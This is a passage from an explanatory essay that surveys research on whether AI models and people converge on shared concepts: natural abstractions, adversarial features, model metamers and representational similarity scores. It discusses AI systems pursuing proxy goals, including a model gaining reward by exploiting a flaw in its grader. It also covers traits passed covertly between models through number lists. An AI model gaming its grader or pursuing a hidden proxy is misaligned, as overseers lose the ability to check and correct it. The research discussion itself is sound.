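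They also cite Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), who argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that AI models are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. Apart from their measurements, Huh and colleagues offer three theoretical reasons for convergence:

- Many tasks. Each task rules out representations that cannot support it, so a model that has to do many tasks has fewer to choose from. Predicting all kinds of text, for example, involves a great many tasks.
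- Large capacity. If there is a best representation, a large model is more likely to be able to get close to it. Small models may settle for different rough approximations.
- A bias towards simplicity. Deep networks tend to find simple solutions among those that fit the data. Huh and colleagues expect this tendency to be stronger in larger models, which would narrow the range of solutions further.

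All three are better reasons to expect models to resemble one another than to resemble people. They apply to people only if evolution and experience have pushed human minds far enough towards the same representation. If people stopped well short of it, the strongest models could converge on concepts that no person has. A concept that is simple for a network also may not have a short description.

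Huh and colleagues also limit their argument to systems trained to do well on many tasks. A system trained on one narrow task may rely on shortcuts that no other system would use. The CoinRun agent was trained this way, so the argument barely applies to it.

### Criticism of the programme

Jenner and colleagues agree that good summaries of the world are possible, and they think it is very valuable to find out how far AI systems learn concepts that humans can understand. Their main objection in 2023 was that Wentworth's theorems did not support his most important claims. No theorem showed that different learners acquire the same abstractions, or that the useful summaries are small.

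No theorem showed that natural abstractions are separate from one another, either. A learner could track a gear's rotational speed, its temperature, or a weighted sum of the two, and varying the weights gives an endless range of intermediate quantities. The hypothesis holds only if learners settle on speed and temperature rather than on one of the mixtures.

Jenner and colleagues also point out that the theory measures how much information a latent contains but not how a system encodes it. For example, a message scrambled by a cryptographic function still contains all the information in the original. In the theory's terms each determines the other, but recovering the original may be computationally infeasible. Two minds could therefore have equivalent concepts in this sense and still be unable to translate between them. This is probably the most serious of the objections for describability,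 because a description is useful only if somebody can find it.

Another objection is that the results depend on how one divides the world into variables. For example, two particles might always be on the same side of a line. If the variables are their two positions, either position reveals which side they are on, so that information is redundant. Physicists could just as well describe the pair by its centre of mass and the distance between the particles. The distance does not reveal the side, so the redundancy disappears.

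Jenner and colleagues also complained that many of the results held only at infinite distance, where even a gear's rotation becomes irrelevant. They added that Wentworth had not produced a major experiment nearly two years after announcing a project to test the hypothesis.

Wentworth replied in detail and conceded much of this. He agreed that the theory had to deal with encoding and finite distances, and said he was working on both. He also admitted he had been "a bit overexcited" when he called the claim about small summaries basically proven. He said he had run fairly simple experimental checks on networks that read handwritten digits, and was trying to find the right theory quickly rather than produce results that would convince others.

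He disagreed about the choice of variables. Physical influences are local, so he thinks the world has a strongly preferred division into patches of nearby things, and that no learner would have reason to mix together five patches that are far apart. The critics were not fully persuaded, because describing many particles by their centre of mass seems reasonable even though it mixes information from all of them.

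Wentworth and Lorell's 2025 paper deals with one of these objections by proving a theorem that covers finite parts of the world and gives explicit error bounds. But the theorem still measures only information, assumes that the agents agree on how to divide up their observations, and does not prove that learners converge. Wentworth has also warned that anyone trying to apply the work directly to large language models is probably deeply confused about it. The case that today's models share human concepts therefore rests mainly on measurements of those models.

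### From shared concepts to describable goals

If the hypothesis is true, a model should be more likely to have the concept its developers intended, so training could build the goal from that concept instead of a substitute. If training still produces a proxy, it should be more likely to be one that people can describe, such as "the wall" or "the right-hand side".

Wentworth thinks there is at least an 85% chance that the hypothesis holds and that the things people care about, such as trees and other people, are natural abstractions. He is less sure that human values are natural abstractions, mainly because they differ so much between cultures. So a model could share people's concept of a person without having a simple concept of what is good for people.

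Even if models and people share most concepts, people may still be unable to describe a model's goals. A proxy goal could combine familiar concepts in an unfamiliar way, such as a weighted sum of a gear's speed and temperature. People could write down the formula if they knew it, but they would be unlikely to guess it when designing a test.

Reward can also depend on things that are not natural abstractions. In the theory, natural abstractions are information that recurs in many parts of the world and helps to predict distant events, but a model can gain reward by learning a feature that merely correlates with reward in training. For example, a program that grades a model's answers might have a flaw that gives higher scores to certain combinations of punctuation and length. Learning the flaw would increase the model's reward during training but would not help it predict anything else, so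 the theory gives no reason to expect other learners to have a concept for it. Yudkowsky's doubts also remain largely unanswered, since they mainly concern values rather than concepts used only for prediction.

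## The view that agreement holds only on ordinary cases

On a third view, models and people often arrive at the same concepts, but only for the kinds of case that both have learned from. A more capable model then need not have stranger concepts than a weaker one. The danger is that it pursues its goals more effectively, and so reaches the unusual cases where its concepts differ from people's.

### The convergent abstraction hypothesis

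The 2026 essay *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* states this view by analogy with evolution. Sharks, dolphins and the extinct ichthyosaurs had very different ancestors but look alike because they all needed to swim fast without wasting energy. Biologists call this convergent evolution. But the shared shape also depends on having a backbone, which evolved only once. Squid, which have no backbone, look nothing like sharks even though they hunt in the same seas.

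The hypothesis is that learners reach similar concepts when they face similar pressures and learn from similar data. Some pressures are nearly universal. Every learner has limited computation, for example, so it gains by treating an apple as one object instead of tracking its atoms. According to the essay, even visiting aliens would probably have arithmetic, geometry and rough ideas of objects, but concepts such as chairs, money and promises would probably be found mainly in aliens that had studied people. Other concepts may depend on a learner's senses, architecture or training objective.

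Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis explains convergence by the structure of the world. Under the convergent hypothesis, the convergence is real but is not treated as evidence about the world. Two similar networks trained on similar text may agree because they are similar, so their agreement is weak evidence of what a different kind of learner would conclude. Natural latents are then one of several sources of agreement. *An ontology of representations limits of universality* takes the related position that current models are converging on the human-scale world as human instruments and theories present it.

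Several commenters on *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* found the difference unclear. One pointed out that wings evolved repeatedly because of the physics of flight, so convergence can't be separated from the structure of the world. Another argued that nearly all learners face the pressures that matter, which are to predict well and to use time and memory efficiently. This commenter thought that if learners had to share more than these pressures before they agreed, the hypothesis would lose the strength that makes natural abstraction interesting.

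The objection is fair for concepts like arithmetic, which nearly every learner should have under both hypotheses. The hypotheses differ more clearly when the learner changes but the world stays the same. Under the natural abstraction hypothesis, a new architecture or objective should seldom change the main concepts of a learner that predicts well, whereas under the convergent hypothesis it could change them a good deal.

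### Why goals reach the unusual cases

A classifier labels whatever pictures people give it, whereas a system with a goal helps choose what happens next and favours the outcomes that score highest by its own concept of the goal.

As an invented example, suppose a model's score for "apple" matches people's judgement on 999 pictures in every 1,000. The remaining picture shows no apple but scores higher than any real apple. A tester who checks 100 random pictures has about a 10% chance of finding a mismatch:

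1 − 0.999^100 ≈ 0.095

A system that searches 10,000 pictures for the highest score will almost certainly pick one with no apple:

1 − 0.999^10,000 ≈ 0.99995

This happens only because the mismatches score highest. If the model's errors were small, or made its scores too low, the same search would find a real apple.

In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) connect the problem to Goodhart's law, which holds that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. They distinguish agreement on most cases, which ordinary test sets measure, from agreement on all cases, which has to be tested by actively searching for failures.

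The view also implies that a proxy can seem to have a human name that doesn't fully describe it. A tester who sees a feature respond to apples will name it "apple", and the name will be right for nearly every picture the tester looks at, but it will be wrong in the cases that optimization favours.

*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* applies this to moral concepts. Some people think that Claude Opus 3, an Anthropic language model, learned a fairly general concept of good. If that concept is natural, people could more safely hand decisions to such a system. If it is only convergent, it may agree with the human concept in many ways and still fail once a powerful system optimizes for it. The author does not know which is true, and so worries about heavier use of reinforcement learning.

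### Predictive features that people cannot see

Much of the evidence comes from image classifiers built between 2019 and 2024, which are far weaker than today's leading models. It starts with adversarial examples, which are pictures altered too slightly for people to notice but enough to make a network give the wrong label. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that many of these examples exploit features that do predict the correct label, whereas many researchers had treated the examples as glitches.

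They define a feature f as a function that gives each picture x a number, scaled to average zero. For a task with two labels, y = +1 and y = −1, the feature is useful if its value tends to agree with the label:

E[y × f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

Here E means the average over pictures. The feature is robust if it stays useful after an adversary makes the worst permitted small change δ to each picture:

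E[min over δ of y × f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A non-robust feature is useful but fails this second test.

To find out whether networks learn from non-robust features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks mislabelled to people. For example, they would slightly change a photograph of a dog so that a standard network classified it as a cat, then label it "cat". They trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on ordinary photographs with the correct labels. In one version they chose the new labels at random. In the other, they gave all the pictures in a class the same wrong label, so that a network relying on what people can see would learn to give wrong answers.

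| Training pictures | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on a restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, with random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, with a fixed wrong label for each class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so guessing would give 10% accuracy. The networks had therefore learned a lot about real photographs from information that people could not see. In the version with random labels, a little of the accuracy may come from visible features that the alterations strengthened. Visible features cannot explain the accuracy in the version with fixed labels, because there they point to the wrong answer.

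These features come close to being alien concepts, and different networks seem to share them. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on altered pictures. Adversarial examples made for the original network were more likely to fool the architectures that had learned more from these pictures. So models can converge on features that people lack.

However, some adversarial images make partial sense to people. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) discusses an experiment in which people guessed how a computer would label such images and scored well above chance on most of them.

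Later work also suggests that some adversarial examples don't involve an unfamiliar feature. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes those that use non-robust features from "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in one network's weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) offers another explanation, that features in superposition share neurons and interfere with one another, so small changes to many unrelated features can add up to a large change in one. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) found that superposition is enough to make toy models and vision transformers vulnerable, but did not show that it is necessary.

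If interference is the main cause, every feature involved could be an ordinary one that people can describe, and the disagreement would come from how the model stores those features. But it is harder to see how a new network could learn to recognize real photographs from interference alone, so both explanations are probably partly true.

### Inputs that a model treats as the same

Models also ignore differences that are obvious to people. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) studied these differences in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* by creating model metamers. They recorded a network's activations at one stage for a natural picture, then adjusted random noise step by step until it produced almost the same activations. Every later stage responded to the two inputs in nearly the same way, so the network gave them the same label.

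People sorted the resulting images into 16 categories. They did worse on metamers from later stages of ten standard vision models and came close to chance at the last stages, where many metamers looked like noise. The problem remained in the five models that had trained on larger datasets, and it also appeared in networks that learned without human labels and in two speech-recognition networks. If a system's goal were to produce the late-stage activations that a bird normally causes, some images that look like noise to people would achieve it.

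Unlike non-robust features, these mismatches were mostly peculiar to one network. Other networks also had trouble recognizing a model's late-stage metamers, and they generally did better on the ones that people recognized more often. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) found that late-stage metamers matched to several models at once can look natural and be recognizable, while those matched to a single network remain unrecognizable. Comparing several models might therefore expose a quirk of one of them before anyone could describe it, but would be less likely to expose a non-robust feature that they all share.

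Adversarial training, in which a network is trained on pictures altered to fool it, reduced the mismatch. It made metamers more recognizable, though people still could not recognize all of them. But across 25 adversarially trained networks, Feather and colleagues found no significant correlation between how well a network resisted such attacks and how recognizable its metamers were.

The search method also affects how strange the images look. Feather and colleagues found poor recognition with every optimization method they tried. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) used a gradient-free method and found late-stage images that other networks recognized far more often than they recognized metamers. The inputs that a model treats as the same evidently include both recognizable pictures and noise.

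### Classifiers that use several resolutions

Fort and Lakshminarayanan tried to bring a classifier's concepts closer to people's by changing its input. People see an object at many distances and levels of blur, and their eyes constantly make small movements. They imitated this by giving the classifier each picture at four resolutions at once, from 32 by 32 pixels down to 4 by 4, with added noise and small shifts. They also combined predictions from several layers, because altering a picture of a dog so that the final layer classifies it as a car often leaves earlier layers still classifying it as a dog.

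When researchers altered pictures to change this classifier's answer, the changes often made sense to people. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* describes a cloud that became a "mountain" when it gained a dark outline and its white areas became snow, and an elephant that became a "dinosaur" when it turned green and grew spikes. The paper concludes that human-like visual concepts emerge from internet photographs, but only in architectures with some constraint that makes them consistent across scales.

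Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported that the classifier remained about 72% accurate on CIFAR-10 and about 48% on the harder CIFAR-100 under a standard set of attacks, which could change each colour value by at most 8 steps out of 255. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) showed in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* that these attacks were too weak, because the classifier's randomness and its way of combining layers hid the direction in which an attacker should change the picture. They therefore designed their attacks on a version that averaged the layers, and they averaged out the randomness. They then used the resulting pictures on the original classifier.

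Zhang and colleagues attacked models trained with the published code and cut accuracy under attack from 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10 and from 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100. These figures come from a corrected version of their report, as a bug in the first version had allowed changes ten times too large. Some but not all of the successful changes looked meaningful to people.

The classifier therefore supports the claim that a change of architecture can produce human-like concepts less strongly than the essay suggests. Its failure still fits the broader view, because the agreement held under one search but failed under a better one. The failure also means that a tester cannot rely on a model's concepts just because some of the model's mistakes look sensible.

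### Planetary orbits

Orbits make a useful test because physicists already know the law behind them. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on 10 million simulated solar systems. It learned to predict where planets would go next in systems it hadn't seen, with an R² above 0.9999. (R² is the share of variation that predictions account for, so 1 is perfect.)

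The researchers then tested whether it had learned the law that governs the force between a planet and its sun:

F ∝ m₁m₂/r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. They trained the network further on examples of this force and had it predict the force elsewhere. A network that already tracked masses and distances should have needed few examples, but this one predicted the force poorly. A program that searches for formulas found a different law in each of five samples of solar systems, and none was correct. One of them was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not depend on distance. A simple method given the true masses, positions and velocities recovered the correct law every time.

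The network probably did not contain five strange laws of gravity, because a formula search can return nonsense when predictions are merely bad. More likely, it had no single law to apply across tasks.

Vafa and colleagues also tested networks trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The moves these networks ranked highest were legal more than 99% of the time. On new tasks, however, the networks tended to treat different boards alike if the same next moves were legal on each. Predicting legal moves had not required them to tell those boards apart. The networks had therefore replaced the board with a concept that people can easily describe, "which moves are legal".

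Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the orbit network's problems to how its input positions were encoded. Each coordinate was one of 7,000 separate symbols, and the encoding did not show which symbols stood for neighbouring places. They used ordinary numbers instead, added noise during training, and varied how many past positions the network could use.

When a network was given 100 past positions, its activations encoded the size and orientation of the planet's ellipse almost perfectly (R² ≈ 0.998) and the force less accurately (about 0.9). When a network was given only two, its activations encoded the force almost perfectly (about 0.999) and the ellipse less accurately (about 0.9). The first network's encoding was more like Kepler's description of orbits as ellipses, and the second's was more like Newton's explanation of them by forces.

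This is good evidence for the convergent hypothesis, because the same simulated physics led to different concepts when only the architecture changed. The Kepler-like network made more accurate long-range predictions because noise affected it less, so better prediction did not lead to the deeper concept. Liu and colleagues suspect that only a force-based model would do well in situations very unlike its training, but they did not test this.

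Ellipses and forces are both human concepts, so in this case the architecture only affected which describable concept the network learned. But the method could not easily have found a concept that humans can't describe, because Liu and colleagues looked for quantities they had chosen in advance. They note that such a search requires knowing what to look for. Finding a quantity this way also shows only that the network encodes it, not that the network uses it.

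### Evidence from larger language models

Vafa and colleagues ran a small version of their force test on three commercial language models, OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of five solar systems, a model received 450 positions of a planet and the size of the force at ten of them, without being told that the numbers were forces. Most of its estimates for the remaining positions were poor. The masses don't change within a system, so a solver who thought of the inverse-square law would have needed only one of the ten values. Newton's law appeared many times in the models' training text, so their poor estimates probably came from failing to apply a familiar concept to unlabelled numbers. Much stronger models have since replaced all three.

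Language models can also learn from signals in their training data that people cannot read. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers instruct one model to be obsessed with cats and have it continue lists of numbers. A second model, trained further on the numbers alone, sometimes starts giving cat-themed answers. Earlier researchers found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models. The 2026 paper attributes it to LoRA, a training method that adjusts a small set of added weights, but studies only open models because OpenAI does not publish the details of its procedure. If that explanation is right, the effect has more to do with the training method than with any regularity in the world that people have missed. In any case, people can easily describe the trait, even though they cannot see it in the numbers.

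*Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs* (2025) comes closer to repeating Ilyas and colleagues' experiment with text. The researchers took a small, high-quality set of instructions and replaced each with a string that looks garbled to people but models treat as equivalent. They trained models on these strings and compared their answers with those of models trained on the originals. A win rate of 50% would mean the two did equally well. The models trained on garbled text won 49.78% of comparisons for Llama-3-8B, 47.13% for Gemma-2-9B and 52.22% for the larger Llama-3-70B.

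The result may be weaker evidence about alien concepts than it first appears. The models seem to work out an ordinary meaning from the relevant pieces of each string and ignore the rest. Training of this kind may also depend more on the example answers than on the instructions. The two Llama models did about equally well, so the experiment gives little evidence that larger models are better or worse at using text that people cannot read.

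## Do models converge, with one another and with people, as they grow?

Researchers have also compared whole representations to see how similar two systems are and whether they grow more alike with scale. Models could become more similar to one another without becoming more similar to people. For example, the image classifiers that shared non-robust features were all using patterns that people cannot see.

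### Counting shared neighbours

Representational alignment is the degree to which two systems treat the same inputs as similar or different. Researchers compare these similarities instead of comparing activations number by number, because two models have different numbers of neurons and the same position in each model's list of activations can mean different things. In Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026), the AI researcher Ilia Sucholutsky describes one popular way to assess alignment as "measuring the similarity of similarities".

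The mutual nearest-neighbour score does this by counting. Suppose two models process the same 1,000 inputs. For each input, one lists the ten others whose activations are closest to it in the first model, and then the ten that are closest in the second. If the two lists have three inputs in common, the score for that input is 3/10 = 0.3. The score for the pair of models is the average over all the inputs. If the models were unrelated, each input on the first list would have 10 chances in 999 of being on the second, so the score would be about

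10/999 ≈ 0.01

The method also works for a vision model and a language model, provided that one gets pictures and the other gets their captions.

Huh and colleagues used this score to test their Platonic representation hypothesis. They compared 78 vision models with various architectures, training data and objectives. The models that did well on a range of visual tasks had similar representations, while the weak ones differed more from one another. They also compared vision models with language models, using captioned pictures from Wikipedia. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more closely it tended to match the vision models.

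The match between pictures and text is the more striking result, because most of the models had learned from only one of the two. Phillip Isola, the paper's senior author, told Quanta Magazine that the two kinds of model align "because they're both shadows of the same world". But the score reached only 0.16, meaning that the two models' lists shared an average of at most 1.6 neighbours out of ten. That is far above chance, but Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining mismatch is noise or a sign of major differences.

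The score also rose when the captions were more detailed. Alexei Efros, a computer vision researcher who has advised three of the paper's four authors but thinks they are wrong, told Quanta Magazine that the Wikipedia pictures and captions contain very similar information by design. He argues that most of what people encounter has features that are hard to translate. A caption contains only what somebody could put into words, so a test that uses captions mainly detects agreement about things people can describe, rather than about alien concepts.

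Narrow training seems to reduce agreement between models. CLIP, a vision model trained to match pictures with captions, aligned with the language models better than other vision models did, but it aligned less well after further training to classify ImageNet photographs. This fits the exception Huh and colleagues make for narrowly trained systems.

### Correcting the scores for chance

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that larger models can get higher similarity scores without being any more alike, and identified two causes.

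Width, the number of activations in a layer, mainly affects global measures, which use the similarity between every pair of inputs. A common one is centered kernel alignment (CKA), which runs from 0 to 1. Two unrelated models get a CKA above zero, and this chance score rises as the layers get wider relative to the number of inputs. In these experiments, the widest layers had eight times as many activations as inputs. The nearest-neighbour score largely avoids the problem, because its chance level depends only on the number of neighbours and the number of inputs.

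The other cause is depth. Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. A 12-layer model and a 24-layer model have 288 pairs of layers to compare, while two 48-layer models have 2,304. Even if every score were due to chance, the best of 2,304 would usually be higher than the best of 288.

To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to the right pictures. They then repeated the whole calculation many times, including the choice of the best layers. They took the score that only about 5% of the shuffled runs exceeded as a threshold and rescaled the real score:

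calibrated score = (real score − threshold) / (1 − threshold)

Any score below the threshold counts as zero. Suppose a small model scores 0.40 against a threshold of 0.25, and a large one scores 0.50 against a threshold of 0.40. Their calibrated scores are 0.15/0.75 = 0.20 and 0.10/0.60 ≈ 0.17, so the large model no longer scores higher.

Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between CKA and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after calibration. For Procrustes distance, another global measure, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39, while for the nearest-neighbour score it stayed near 0.85. In a further test, they found no agreement between models on how far apart nearby inputs were. They conclude that as models become more capable, the models increasingly agree on which inputs are neighbours, but probably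 not on the distances between them or on the overall layout. They call this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis.

### Later disputes about what converges

In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) objected that the measures in this comparison differed in more than whether they were local or global. The local measure used only which inputs are related, whereas the global ones also depended on how far apart the inputs are. So they built a global measure that does not compare distances. For each model, they found the shortest network of links that connects all the inputs, known as a minimum spanning tree, and counted the links that two models had in common. After calibration, this score generally rose with capability, much as the nearest-neighbour score did.

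They then required the distances to agree as well, giving each shared link less weight the more its length differed between the models. At one setting, a link whose length differed by 10% counted for about 0.39 of a full link. There, the average score fell to 39% of its original value for neighbours and 35% for the tree. As they made the requirement stricter, the rise in scores with capability also flattened out. These results suggest that models converge on which things go together, both locally and globally, but much less on how close those things are.

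A month later, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, disputed parts of both papers. A minimum spanning tree always includes the link from each input to its single nearest neighbour. In the models they studied, these links made up about 88% of the links that two trees shared, so the new global measure mostly repeats a local one.

Shi and colleagues also argue that calibrating the best match over all layers can itself remove a global trend. In the LLaMA-1 family of language models, calibration changed the trend from 0.68 to −0.85, and they could predict the drop from features of each model on its own. When they instead compared fixed layers, in the middle or at the end of the models, the trend in calibrated CKA kept its direction. They therefore regard global convergence as an open question.

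Shi and colleagues also discuss an earlier study, *Back into Plato's Cave*, which found that the nearest-neighbour score falls sharply on larger sets of inputs. This is partly because ten neighbours out of 1,000 are the closest 1%, while ten out of 100,000 are the closest 0.01%, so models must agree on much finer distinctions to score as well on the larger set. In some of Shi and colleagues' tests, the score stayed nearly stable when the number of neighbours grew in proportion to the number of inputs.

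Language models also agree less with one another on fine distinctions than on broad ones. In *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, Wu and Khosla (2026) ranked all pairs of sentences by how far apart each of 16 models placed them. Across all pairs, the rankings of two models had an average correlation of about 0.53. The average fell to about 0.31 when Wu and Khosla counted only pairs in which one sentence was among the other's closest 20%, and to about 0.10 for the closest 0.5%.

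Wu and Khosla asked which kind of agreement is stronger in a given pair of models, whereas Gröger and colleagues asked which kind grows with capability. Both findings can be right if agreement about close neighbours is low but rising.

The low agreement on close neighbours is probably the more important result for proxy goals. An intended goal and its proxy apply to almost the same situations in training, so telling them apart requires a fine distinction. Two models could agree that a sentence is about medicine and still differ on whether it describes a patient who is recovering or one who only reports feeling better.

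Wu and Khosla also found less agreement on unusual text, such as unstructured lists of words and sentences made of nonsense words. One would expect this if models agree mainly on the kinds of input they have learned from. Christopher Wolfram, who studies similarity between language models, raised the same worry to Quanta Magazine, asking what would happen "if you did some weirder dataset".

The most secure finding from this dispute is that, when tested on captioned pictures, more capable models group inputs more similarly. The evidence for this is narrow, however. Gröger et al. and You et al. both used 1,024 pictures from the same Wikipedia collection, and language models from the BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families, which are several years old and much weaker than today's best.

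### Likeness that comes from architecture

Shuffling the inputs shows whether two models have more in common than chance would produce, but not whether they learned what they share. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, included untrained models to test this. They studied 16 language models with between 1.5 billion and 72 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The models worked on 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and common misconceptions.

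By two measures, the 14 models with up to 14 billion parameters were less alike after training. The trained versions had an average CKA of 0.612 with one another, compared with 0.864 for versions whose parameters were still random. The share of common neighbours was also lower in the trained versions, at 0.435 compared with 0.592.

A likely explanation is that all the models are transformers. Even with random parameters, a transformer's activations depend on its input, so two problems with similar wording may produce similar activations in every transformer. Shuffling would not correct for this, because the resemblance is real even though no model had to learn it. The match between vision and language models is harder to explain this way, because a picture and its caption share no words or pixels.

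The size of the gap may depend on which layers one compares. In their middle layers, the trained models had an average CKA of 0.944, higher than the figure for the random models. The result also concerns the effect of training rather than capability, so it doesn't show that strong trained models are less alike than weak ones.

Usama and Chang found that the models were most alike while taking in a problem. They split each model at the first layer where its activations could be used to predict, better than chance, whether its answer would be correct. The average similarity (CKA) was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it. If this is right, models can encode a situation in the same way and then do different things with it, which is relevant to goals because they affect what a model does. But the result needs replication, because the low figure is hard to reconcile with the 0.917 the same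 paper reports for deep layers in another comparison.

The models were also more alike on problems that most of them failed (0.897) than on problems that most of them solved (0.830). The difference was about as large when the researchers included two models with 70 billion and 72 billion parameters. In mathematics the pattern reversed, with 0.76 for hard problems and 0.89 for easy ones. Usama and Chang suggest that there are few correct ways to do arithmetic, so models that succeed must work similarly. On other kinds of problems, a high similarity score may mean only that the models fail in similar ways.

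There is also evidence that models converge on subjects that everyday language hardly covers. The Decoder's *Scientific AI models trained on different data* reports that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology compared 59 scientific models and found similar representations of molecules, materials and proteins, even though some models read molecules as strings of code and others used the positions of atoms in space. Imperial College London's *Imperial study finds AI models share a common "language" for materials* reports that seven models that simulate atoms organize atomic environments in similar ways. Chemists can describe some of what these seven models share, such as trends across the periodic table, but neither study shows how much of the rest they could describe.

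### Image models and people

The evidence that larger models become more like people is weaker for images than for language. In 2023, Muttenthaler and colleagues compared image models with people's judgements of which objects are similar. A model's training data and objective strongly affected how well it matched people, but its scale had hardly any effect. If capacity alone made models converge with people, scale should have mattered more.

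Linsley, Serre and colleagues found that as image classifiers became more accurate at naming objects, they became worse at predicting activity in a part of the brain that recognizes objects. This looks like the falling part of Olah's curve. But classifying photographs is a narrow task, and some of the extra accuracy may have come from predictive features that people don't use, like those in Ilyas and colleagues' altered pictures. The result is therefore better evidence that training can reward a departure from human vision than that capability in general causes one.

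More recent image generators share some peculiarities of human vision. *Do Generative Priors Align with Human Naturalness Perception?* (Fukiage, 2026) tested 25 image and video generators on pictures before and after they were altered. These generators learn to remove noise from pictures, and a generator's error on a picture roughly measures how unlikely that picture is given what the generator has learned. The paper compared how much each alteration increased the error with how much less natural people found the altered picture.

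Some of the alterations turned the eyes and mouth of a face upside down. People find this grotesque when the face is upright but hardly notice it when the whole face is upside down, which psychologists call the Thatcher effect. The generators' errors followed the same pattern. The correlation between the best generators' errors and people's ratings reached 0.84 on faces and 0.64 on scenes with altered shadows, reflections or lighting.

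An upside-down face is physically no harder to check than an upright one, so this is good evidence that learning from photographs can produce human-like perception, including its weaknesses. The match was incomplete, as people remained sensitive to small mismatches in the colour of a reflection while the generators' response weakened. Fukiage also chose alterations because psychologists already knew how people react to them, so the comparison was unlikely to reveal a regularity that only the generators use.

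### Language models and people

Studies of language models more often find that larger ones are closer to people. In 2023, *Large language models partially converge toward human-like concept organization* compared four families of models with knowledge bases such as WikiData, which record how people classify things. Bigger and better models organized concepts more like the knowledge bases did. Huh and colleagues report that models trained only on text represented colours at distances that closely matched how different the colours look to people. Earlier researchers had found that the match was closer in larger models.

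In *Human-like conceptual representations emerge from language prediction*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave language models descriptions of objects and asked them for the word each one described. They used the activations just before the answer as the model's representation of the object. Across 67 open models, those that were better at finding the right word had representations closer to those of LLaMA3-70B, one of the strongest in the group.

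The researchers then used LLaMA3-70B's representations to predict which of three objects people would pick as the odd one out. The predictions were right 63.2% of the time. Guessing would give 33.3%, and because people don't always agree, the highest achievable score was about 67.7%. The model therefore covered most of the distance between guessing and the maximum:

(63.2 − 33.3)/(67.7 − 33.3) ≈ 0.87

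An older method based on which words occur together scored 48.1%. The people judged pictures, while the model had only descriptions, so they did not need the same kind of input to agree. However, the test used familiar objects, for which all three views of convergence predict good agreement.

*Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations* (Hong, Shao and Feng, 2026) compared how twenty people and five language models rated 766 Mandarin words on ten dimensions of meaning, including perception, space, time, emotion and animacy. The larger models came closer to the human ratings on eight dimensions, but there was no significant improvement with size for emotion (p = 0.083) or animacy (p = 0.211).

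The evidence for this trend is limited. OpenAI has not published the sizes of its models, so Hong and colleagues ranked the five by outside estimates, from GPT-3.5 at the bottom to GPT-4.1 at the top. On overall structure, the other four models were all significantly closer to people than GPT-3.5 was, so one weak model may account for much of the trend. A model's rank explained only about 16% of the variation in how closely models matched individual raters. The lack of a trend on two dimensions is also weak evidence that growth will never help there, because the study ranked only five models.

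In Hong and colleagues' study, the largest differences between human and model ratings were for animacy, emotion and how social a word is. Emotion and animacy are the kind of exception Yudkowsky might expect, since he doubts that AI systems will share concepts closely tied to human minds. Hong and colleagues also recorded the brain activity of a storyteller and 22 listeners, and tested how well the ratings accounted for the activity that speaker and listener shared.

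Other researchers compare brain activity with a model's activations directly. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 25 such studies based on brain scans. In most of them, researchers gave people and a model the same material, then found the weighted sums of the model's activations that best predicted the brain's responses. The correlation between the predicted and actual responses is the model's brain score. Several studies found higher scores for larger models. In one, each tenfold increase in size raised the score by about the same amount.

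But larger models usually have wider layers, which give the prediction more numbers to combine. They could score higher for this reason without having more brain-like features, much as wider models get a higher CKA. The review describes a study by Lin and colleagues that controlled for width by comparing trained models with untrained ones of the same architecture and width. With this control, the advantage of larger models shrank or reversed, and training may have contributed less in the larger ones.

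López-Cardona and colleagues still conclude that the evidence overall favours closer alignment in larger and more capable models. Lin and colleagues' result casts doubt on that conclusion where it depends on size. Another study in the review found that models trained on 100 million words, a realistic amount for a growing child, matched the brain nearly as well as models trained on billions, and that further improvement at predicting text brought no closer match. Hong and colleagues' comparison avoids the problem of width, because every model supplied the same ten ratings for each word. But a model can give the ratings a person would without using the same concepts internally.

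These studies also do not test what happens above human level. When researchers ask which of three objects is the odd one out, people's choices define the right answer, so no model can do better than people. A steady rise towards human level on familiar words is therefore compatible with the later divergence that Olah and Hewitt et al. expect.

### Why similarity scores say little about hidden proxies

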